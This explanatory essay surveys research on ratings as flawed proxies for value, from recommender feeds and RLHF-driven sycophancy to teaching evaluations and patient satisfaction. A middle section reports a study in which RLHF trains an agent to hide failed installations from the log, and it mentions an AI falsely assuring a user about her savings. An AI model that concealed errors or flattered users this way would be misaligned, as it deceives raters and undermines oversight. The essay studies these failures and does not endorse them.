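Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that this effect is very weak when the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution. If the gap follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. The paper adds that feedback loops between a recommender system and its users might produce such errors.

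The assumption that the goal and the error are independent matters less here than the assumption that they are normally distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and found that the nature of the effect didn't change as long as extreme values of both were very rare. In the model above, if c = 1, a correlation between Q and M also doesn't change the sign of the result, because it cancels out of the covariance.

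### The same selection in a chatbot

RLHF also selects by rating, with a chatbot's possible answers in place of videos. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a rule for when this selection makes a trait more common, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The rule does not assume normal distributions. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. The answer's score from the preference model is r, and β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. A trait becomes more common if it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the original model's answers. When β is small, this means that answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it.

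Suppose a user asks how to avoid the glass in table salt, and the original model plays along with the mistake 10% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Of the raters who compare the two answers, 60% share the user's belief and prefer the answer that plays along. As in the earlier example with 60% believers, the preference model scores that answer about 0.4 higher, so training multiplies the odds of playing along by 1.5^β. The trained model plays along 14% of the time with β = 1, 46% with β = 5 and 86% with β = 10, although only 60% of raters preferred that answer.

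Shapira and colleagues find a similar effect when a company skips this training, has the original model draft several answers, and shows the user whichever scores highest. With ten drafts, at least one goes along with the user 65% of the time, and the user sees that draft if it scores even slightly higher than the others.

If the original model never goes along with the error, the formula multiplies a probability of zero, so a model that is confident of the facts is well protected in this idealised setting. The same formula favours accuracy if most raters prefer the correction.

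### Asking people instead of watching them

Many companies began using surveys because engagement had misled them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this can happen even to a company that only wants its users to be happy. It compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

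They model the user as two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, an item tempts it to go straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self wants to leave. As long as the visit is worth making, the expected results are

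items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items the user views only on impulse.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user views five items on average and gains 10. A company could double the session to ten items in either of two ways. It could make its content interesting for longer, which raises q to 0.9 and the user's gain to 20, or it could make the content more tempting, which raises p to about 0.83 and cuts the gain to 5. If the company makes its content even more tempting, sessions get longer until the visit is worth nothing to the user, who then quits.

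Surveys help because the reflective self answers them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction. The company can trust its engagement data more if satisfaction rises, and should rely on it less if satisfaction falls.

This corrects for the conflict between the two selves but not for false beliefs, because the model assumes that users can accurately estimate how much they gain from the platform. Suppose a viewer never acts on impulse and believes that each health warning is worth 3 to her, when it is really worth 0.5. With W = 1 and q = 0.8, she watches five and reports a gain of 10, but loses 2.5. She rates her longest sessions most highly, so a company relying on the check would keep her watching. She never quits either, because her reflective self holds the false belief.

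### Weighting several signals

A feed usually combines surveys with clicks, likes and other signals, and somebody has to decide how much each should count. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyse this choice with a model in which two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed. Their model scores a signal on three qualities:

- its faithfulness to value, meaning how much more often the user gives that signal to the better item than to the worse one
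- its noise, meaning how much random error there is in the system's prediction of it
- its resistance to gaming, meaning how costly it is for producers to drive it up without improving the item

If producers don't try to game the system, the best weights for the user are proportional to

faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 2 and an error variance of 4, while clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and an error variance of 1. Clicks should then count twice as much as likes, even though likes are more faithful to what the user values. This gives companies a legitimate reason to rely on plentiful behavioural data when surveys are scarce.

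When producers game the system, resistance to gaming makes no difference to the user in this model. Both producers put in the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and only the producers are worse off. This holds only if gaming is equally hard for both. Someone willing to make false claims about salt can make his video more alarming with no effort, whereas an honest doctor cannot, so their efforts would not cancel out.

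Milli and colleagues applied their formula to data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The weights it produced gave users more value than weights that ignored noise. They also reduced misinformation, which the formula did not target. This is some evidence that what users value and what is accurate often go together, though it comes from reanalysing old data, not from changing a live feed.

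The formula can't detect a misled rater by itself. It defines an item's true value as what the user would think of it on reflection, and reflection alone won't give a misled user the missing facts. In the invented figures used earlier, believers gave the false salt video 4.8 stars and the accurate one 4.0, so for them star ratings have a faithfulness of −0.8. The model can reverse such a signal, so that a high rating counts against an item, but a company can do this only if it already knows which video is accurate. A company that treats the stars as the user's true value would record +0.8 in favour of the false video.

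### Raters who see only part of what an AI did

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who judge an AI agent's work without seeing all of it. A user who asks an agent to install software, for example, may see only a log of the results. The model has four steps:

1. The agent acts, and what it does has a true value, G.
2. The rater sees only some of this and forms a belief about what probably happened.
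3. She works out the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, and tends to prefer whichever piece of work has the higher average.
4. RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks to her.

Call the average true value of an agent's behaviour J and its average apparent value J_obs. The two differ only where the rater overestimates or underestimates the work:

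J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the trained agent's work by more than she would the best agent's, so it looks better to her. In overjustification, she underestimates the trained agent's work by less, but its true value is lower because the agent put too much effort into proving what it did.

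They prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, at least one of these failures must occur. This follows from the equation because the trained agent's work looks better than the best agent's but is worth less, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that has installed the drivers for a graphics card, worth 1 point, and can try to install CUDA, a package that runs calculations on the card. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, but hiding a failure deducts a further point because the user dislikes it. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If only the driver installation appears in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

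| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. A visible failure gets a total of −4, while the rater scores a hidden one at −2 because she isn't sure that a silent log conceals a failure. She isn't especially gullible, since she would have to be more than five-sixths sure of a concealed failure before the agent scored higher by showing its errors.

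Overjustification occurs when the rater trusts the agent too little. In this example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and the chance of success is again one half. By default, the log shows only failures. The agent can choose a detailed log that also includes proof of success, but the user dislikes reading it, so a successful installation is then worth only 4 points. If NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed it.

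| After installing Python, the agent | True value added | Added value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 |
| installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 |
| installs NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF chooses the detailed log, which gives the user half a point less on average. If the rater is more confident, say 90% sure, that silence means success, stopping looks worth 4.5 points and the agent learns not to install NumPy. No level of trust makes the default log look best, because stopping always produces the silent log that the rater takes as a sign of success, while trying to install sometimes produces a visible failure.

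Lang and colleagues show that a system that knew exactly what the rater believes could recover the true values from her choices in the NumPy example. It could not do so in the CUDA example, because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. The system could learn only the average value of the two cases from her choices. In three of four small simulations, training that took account of the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour, including one where the theory did not guarantee this. Ordinary RLHF did not find it in any of the four.

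These results assume a single rater who calculates averages correctly and provides unlimited comparisons. The theorem about the two failures also requires that the same events always produce the same log. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues regard their model as optimistic in this respect. The model may be pessimistic in another respect, because the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the agent learns to exploit them. If she knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true values would be equal on average, and the agent would have no incentive to deceive her. A rater who had caught the agent hiding errors a few times would come somewhat closer to knowing how it behaved.

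The model also leaves out agents that tell the rater how they did. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing. The man in the supermarket does much the same.

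## Experiments on what raises ratings without raising accuracy

The mathematics above assumes that a falsehood can raise its own rating. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to ask people to rate content of known accuracy.

What a rating shows depends on the question raters were asked. A rater who calls a false answer accurate has misjudged it, but one who is asked only which answer they prefer may choose the false one because they like its tone, even if they noticed the error. A chatbot trained on either response would learn to give the false answer, but better information might correct the misjudgement without changing the preference for a friendly tone.

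### One personality sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the clinical psychologist Bertram Forer described giving his introductory psychology students, at their request, a test he had devised that covered hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, each of the 39 students received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it, but all the sketches were identical. They consisted of 13 statements, most of which Forer had copied from a newsstand astrology book.

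The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from zero to five. Sixteen gave it a five and 18 gave it a four, and the average was about 4.3. They rated the test itself just as highly, and only one student gave it less than a four.

Many of the statements were probably true. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and all 38 may have been right. They were wrong to credit the test, because they would have received the same sketch whatever they had written. Since they were as likely to approve of a useless test as of a good one, their approval was no evidence that the test worked.

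Nothing in the sketch came from the test, so the test's accuracy cannot explain why students approved of the test. Students who accepted more of the sketch's 13 statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but they didn't tend to rate the test higher. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a two, yet gave the test a four.

The students could have discovered that their sketches were identical by looking at a neighbour's. Forer prevented this by encouraging them to keep their sketches secret and by seating them two seats apart, using a quiz that day as an excuse. Afterwards he read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up and the class burst into laughter. No student could have learned that the sketches were identical by thinking harder about whether their own was accurate.

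Forer gave no comparison group sketches based on the test, so his experiment cannot show how much higher students would have rated a genuine one. His students were also rating their own teacher's test, which may have made them generous.

### Viewers who were asked about accuracy

Bhargava, MacDonald and colleagues (2023), in *How effective are TikTok misinformation debunking videos?*, ran an experiment closer to the salt video case. They showed 1,169 Americans real TikTok videos about one of six false claims, such as that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, can effectively treat COVID-19. One group watched a video making the claim, another watched a video correcting it, and a third watched both. Everyone then watched two more videos on the same topic, one true and one false, and rated each from 0 to 100 for accuracy, reliability and impartiality. The researchers averaged the three ratings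 into a credibility score.

Viewers found the true videos much more credible than the false ones. Among those who had seen the original false video, with or without its correction, the average gap between the true and false videos' scores was 0.98 of the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about five in six of these viewers rated the true video higher. They did this without being told to look anything up, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use ratings as a signal of truth.

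But Bhargava and colleagues had told viewers beforehand that the study was about accuracy, and users surveyed in a feed get no such notice. The true and false videos also differed in other ways, so some viewers may have judged them by tone or production.

The corrections had small effects. Compared with people who saw only the false video, those who then saw its correction agreed with the false claim 0.34 points less on a seven-point scale, and those who saw only the correction agreed 0.23 points less. Watching the correction after the false video raised the credibility rating of the next true video by 3.7 points out of 100. It lowered the rating of the next false video by 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

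So a viewer who learns that there is no glass in table salt may still rate the next false warning about salt almost as highly as before. It is unclear how much the original false videos changed viewers' beliefs, because every group saw a video on its topic before stating its beliefs.

### Assertive answers

Chatbots can state a falsehood in any tone, so researchers can vary the tone and measure its effect on ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) did this with five language models. The researchers instructed the models to answer some requests cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively and persuasively. Online workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

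| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to the workers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most there. The researchers rated only about 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between their figures of 20.3% and 24.6% means little. The gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is far too large to attribute to the small sample, although the researchers conceded that they were not strictly unbiased.

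The workers failed to judge truth, since they were asked directly about factual errors and told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They may have lacked effort more than ability. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and at the median pay of over £13 an hour, they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

A separate group rated the same answers from one to five by whatever criteria they thought important. More assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. These scores reflect how much the raters liked the answers. They may have thought the assertive answers more accurate, or just found them more pleasant to read than answers full of hedging.

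### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions that a language model had answered, along with its explanations, and asked them for the probability that each answer was right. Each participant judged 40 answers, some to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science and others to trivia questions.

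In the first experiment, the models wrote explanations in their usual style. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants assigned the higher probability to the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

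The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses, about nine words, had no explanation, only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if the longer explanations raised confidence as if length made no difference. But participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (54%) than with no explanation (57%).

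Stating the model's certainty did help raters when the statement was accurate. People were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability, participants distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations.

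The researchers told participants judging trivia answers not to look anything up, and most people lacked the expertise for the multiple-choice questions. When participants overruled the model on the multiple-choice questions, their answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model answers they rejected. The experiment therefore measures how well people can judge an answer from its wording, which is often how they judge a chatbot in practice. It provides little evidence about how well people judge answers when they check them.

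Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions on which the models were often unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Current models make fewer mistakes, so fewer wrong answers receive high ratings, but raters have no new way to recognise the ones that remain.

Extra material can also make people more confident in wrong judgments. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes people judging factual claims using retrieved passages or a language model's explanations. When they were wrong, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from zero to one, whereas people without such help knew they were mostly guessing.

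### Medical answers

Most patients can't judge the quality of medical advice even after following it, so it is a harder test of lay ratings than trivia. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine site and had GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI's answers for accuracy. The researchers then compiled three sets of 30 answers: doctors' answers, AI answers graded as highly accurate, and AI answers graded as less accurate.

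In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with one answer per question, without knowing who had written the answers. They imagined being the patient and judged whether each answer was valid, then rated it from one to five on other qualities.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
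| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The comparison between the two kinds of AI answer is the most useful because both came from the same model. Suppose half of a chatbot's medical answers are of the accurate kind. If a lay reader judges one valid, the chance that it is accurate rises only from 50% to 52%, because readers accept nearly everything. If she judges it invalid, the chance falls to about 28%. On these figures, a patient's thumbs-down deserves much more attention than a thumbs-up.

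The low ratings for doctors are harder to interpret. Readers found the doctors' answers more difficult to understand, and some of the answers were hasty and full of typing errors. If the AI's and doctors' answers were equally accurate, as they may have been, it was reasonable to prefer the clearer ones. Six other physicians who compared AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, though physicians who knew the source marked the AI's answers down.

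This last result also raises doubts about the ground truth, because the four physicians who sorted the AI's answers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the answers in the low-accuracy set may have been better than their grades. "Low accuracy" was also a broad category, which could include an answer if most of the physicians replied "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. The experiment still shows that lay readers barely distinguished answers that physicians approved of from answers that physicians had doubts about, but it does not show that readers accepted 87% of dangerous advice.

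### Votes for answers with more citations

A chatbot that searches the web can cite its sources, which ought to help users check its claims without any expertise. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether people reward citations that help them do this. On a public website, users asked their own questions, received answers from two anonymous AI systems, and voted for the one they preferred. Over seven weeks, people in 136 countries cast more than 12,000 votes.

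Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to label each cited page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim it was attached to. They added the counts of each kind to the formula that RLHF uses to turn choices into scores. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit lead on the study's scale in either kind of citation would win about 57% of the votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, which could mean that users noticed some of them or that the sample contained too few to tell.

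An irrelevant citation could be hard to spot. Some of the cited pages covered a related topic, and some claims went only slightly beyond what was on the page, so a user would have had to read the page to notice the problem.

These results don't prove that users believed unsupported claims. Nobody asked them whether the answers were true, and Miroyan and colleagues say that the preferred answer need not be the correct one. The analysis is also correlational. Answers with many citations may be better in other ways, and users also favoured longer answers, though only about half as strongly when they were looking up a fact. Whatever the voters' reasons, a company that trained a chatbot on these votes would be rewarding irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

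### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy gives people a reason to rate advice highly that is unrelated to its length or style. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people in the United States.

The first two experiments used real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose four in which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds.

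| Experiment | Participants | Rise in rated quality of the reply | Rise in belief that they were in the right | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, two tones of voice | 804 | 0.64 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 0.46 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

All the figures are differences, on seven-point scales, between people who received approval and people who received criticism. Those who received approval rated the reply more highly, but also became surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or put things right. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

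The quality rating alone doesn't show that people misjudged the truth, since they may simply enjoy approval. The change in who they thought was in the right is better evidence, at least in the imagined disputes, where their judgments can be compared with the forum's verdict. That verdict is an imperfect standard because it reflects the norms of Reddit's users.

The live chats had no such standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint of the same title that they instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some of the criticized users had presumably behaved well and had good reason to give the criticism a low rating. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference in ratings came from users liking approval and how much came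 from them disliking criticism.

In the second experiment, participants rated a reply 0.64 points lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) helps explain why people like sycophantic AI. In the study, 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say they picked their AI because it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have liked talking to it more without thinking its advice was better.

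Some users appear to mistake sycophancy for better advice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, and in one case as less biased, while becoming more certain of their own views.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the ordinary chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had left out. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version got no special instructions. They first measured how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

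Then 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and 198 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary version. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test.

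Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on standard test questions, not in the conversations that people rated. A policy debate has no answer key, so participants who disliked the accurate version were not choosing false statements over true ones. The accurate version's feedback also did not lead to significantly better emails. The study shows that people can rate a more reliable adviser lower when its reliability brings them no visible benefit.

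### What happens after the survey

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes. Participants spent about 12 minutes on the survey about imagined disputes and about 20 on the live chats. They reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologised. Shekar and colleagues' readers had no illness to worry about. A real patient might check an answer more carefully, or less carefully if she was anxious for reassurance.

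Short experiments also leave out what people learn from repeated use. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will catch some of its mistakes and may come to trust it less. But she will not catch its mistakes about credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, and months of the chatbot agreeing with her could make her more dependent on it than a single chat would. A 20-minute experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. It also cannot reproduce how people choose what to watch and whom to ask, and those choices may bring false warnings to the viewers most inclined to believe them.

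Researchers cannot fill this gap just by asking people later how far they were taken in. Three weeks after his demonstration, Forer asked 32 of his students to write down from memory the ratings they had given, having told them he had erased the names from their rating sheets. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a five, eight remembered giving it a lower score. None of the 32 remembered giving a higher score than they had.

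## Ratings compared with outcomes in teaching, medicine, shopping and work

Some institutions keep records that can show whether satisfied people were better off months or years later. Universities have students' ratings of their teachers and the students' later grades, and researchers can match patients' ratings of their doctors with hospital admissions and deaths. In most of these records, satisfied people also differ from dissatisfied people in other ways, so studies that assign people to a teacher or a tool at random are the most informative.

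### Calculus professors and their students' later grades

At most universities students choose their teachers, and a popular professor may attract better students. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. In core courses, the registrar assigned students at random to sections of about 20, and all sections of a course took the same exam. In calculus, one professor marked the first question for every student and another marked the second, so a generous professor couldn't give her own students an advantage. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take courses that built on calculus, such as Calculus II and aeronautics.

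Carrell and West estimated how much each professor of introductory calculus raised her students' marks in that course and in the later courses. They then ranked the professors on both measures and on their student evaluations.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student evaluations and marks in calculus | 0.36 |
| Student evaluations and marks in later courses | −0.31 |
| Marks in calculus and marks in later courses | −0.68 |

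Students gave higher ratings to professors who helped them do well in calculus, but lower ratings to those who helped them do well in later courses. This was true even when students were asked how much they had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best evaluations.

Carrell and West could only speculate about the reasons. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and some may have taught to it while others spent time on ideas that helped students in later courses. The results for professors with more than three years' experience fit this explanation, since their students did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Alternatively, students who got a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder the following year. In that case a bad teacher would get credit for her students' recovery, and later grades would be a poor measure of teaching.

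The effects were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised her students' marks by about 5% of a standard deviation, in calculus or in later courses. The −0.68 in the table probably exaggerates the conflict between the two kinds of teaching. In Carrell and West's main model, the relationship between them was indistinguishable from zero, and the central estimates imply a correlation of about −0.15. The evidence that evaluations fail to reward lasting benefits is stronger than the evidence that they punish them.

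### How strongly ratings of teachers should track exam results

Many other researchers have compared sections of the same course that shared a final exam. Peter Cohen's 1981 analysis pooled 68 such courses from 41 studies and found a correlation of about 0.43 between ratings of instructors and exam results. According to MindEdge's *Do Student Ratings Really Matter?*, people cited his work for three decades as proof that student ratings were valid.

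Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed Cohen's studies, added newer ones and concluded that ratings and learning were unrelated. They attributed the earlier correlations to small studies and publication bias, according to Campus Morning Mail's *It's the learning not the liking that matters*. A course with ten sections provides only ten pairs of numbers, so a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If journals mostly print significant results, the small studies they print will show large correlations even when the true one is zero. The large studies, in which smaller correlations can be significant, found little or no correlation.

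This is strong evidence against using ratings to rank teachers by how much their students learn. It is weaker evidence that students can't tell who teaches well, because exam results are a noisy measure of teaching. Carrell and West's figures show how noisy. Their estimates for a section of 20 calculus students, after allowing for the students' backgrounds, split the variance of the average mark as follows:

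- 0.0028 from the professor
- 0.0255 from things peculiar to that section, such as a good mix of students
- 0.7012 / 20 = 0.0351 from differences between individual students

At the Air Force Academy, the professor accounts for about 4% of the variance in sections' exam averages. Even ratings that measured the professor's contribution perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with those averages. A correlation near zero is therefore not far below what perfect ratings would produce there, though teachers may differ more at other universities.

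### Students who learned more and felt they had learned less

An experiment can avoid much of this noise by comparing ways of teaching rather than individual teachers. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, did this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, they randomly split each course into two groups for two classes. For the first topic, one group had a polished lecture and the other had an active class, and the groups swapped for the second. Each of the two instructors taught one class of each kind.

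*Are students learning as much as they think they are?* (Deslauriers, 2020) compares an active class with a lecture. In the active class, students spent about five minutes trying each problem in small groups, and then the instructor explained the solution for another five. In the lecture, the instructor spent all ten minutes explaining it. Both groups had the same handouts. At the end of each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a multiple-choice test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

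Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class, which would put the average student ahead of about two-thirds of those who had the lecture. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. After the lecture, they also agreed more strongly that they would like all their physics courses taught that way. A university that used these ratings to choose between the two methods would have chosen the lecture, after which students scored lower.

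Deslauriers and colleagues think the smoothness of the lecture misled the students, much as Nguyen's account of clarity would predict. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture. They also cite an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Viewers of the fluent lecturer expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

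The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts this explanation in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!* (2023). He finds it more plausible that struggling with problems makes students aware of how much they don't know. On his account, students in the active class may have judged their own understanding quite well, while those in the lecture were mistaken about theirs. The ratings would still favor the class where students learned less. Gelman also thinks the paper's title should have mentioned that these were Harvard physics classes, and one of his readers points out that the gain in test scores was about one extra question out of twelve.

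In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with a similar design, medical students instead felt that they had learned more in the active sessions. They had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, and may have been better at judging their own learning. Experience with active learning may also matter. Deslauriers and colleagues accept that students can discover its value for themselves over a semester, but students in their experiment judged the class after an hour, before anyone had seen a test score.

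### Satisfied patients and mortality

Much medical care is a credence good, meaning a service whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even after they receive it. In an interview reproduced in Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan's *How to balance patient satisfaction and quality care*, the physician Joshua Fenton says that in most settings patients cannot see the technical quality of their care.

The best-known study of what happens to satisfied patients, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Respondents reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall from zero to ten. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income,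 insurance, health, smoking and earlier use of medical care. They also had death records for 36,428 of the respondents.

| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter compared with least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit the next year | 8% lower |
| Odds of a hospital admission the next year | 12% higher |
| Total spending on care the next year | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs the next year | 9.1% higher |
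| Risk of death over an average of 3.9 years | 26% higher |

The 26% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 53%. It is also a correlation, because researchers can't assign patients to be satisfied. Seriously ill people may depend on their doctors more and be more grateful to them, and they are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. The most satisfied patients reported better health, and when the researchers left out people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, the difference in mortality rose to 44%.

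Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may get more unnecessary treatment, which can cause side effects and complications. Brenda Sirovich, in a commentary quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, was troubled that the difference in deaths was so much larger than the difference in hospital admissions. Rough arithmetic supports her. About 11% of the sample went into hospital each year, so 12% higher odds of admission mean roughly one more patient per hundred each year. Just under 4% died during the follow-up, so a 26% higher risk of death means roughly one more death per hundred over the whole period. The extra admissions could explain the extra deaths only if about one in five of the additional patients died as a result of going into hospital. Unnecessary drugs might account for some of the gap, but differences between patients that the survey missed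 probably account for more.

The study found no visible survival advantage in a large sample of satisfied patients, though one would hope to see an advantage if satisfaction were a good measure of medical benefit. It doesn't show that pleasing patients increases their risk of death.

Satisfaction can also go with better care. Fenton and colleagues cite research finding that satisfied patients are more likely to follow their doctors' recommendations. A doctor who listens well will also often get a more accurate history. But a doctor can please a patient by giving her an antibiotic or scan she asked for, whether or not it will help. Under the earlier model of quality and misleading appeal, higher ratings should predict better outcomes among doctors who differ mainly in how well they listen, and worse outcomes among doctors who differ mainly in how readily they grant requests.

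What ratings reflect can change when an employer starts rewarding high ones. Doctors can refuse a request and keep the patient satisfied if they address the worry behind it, but Fenton and colleagues note that this requires longer visits. They also cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to provide services of doubtful value, such as advanced imaging for a recent backache.

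### Amazon stars and laboratory tests

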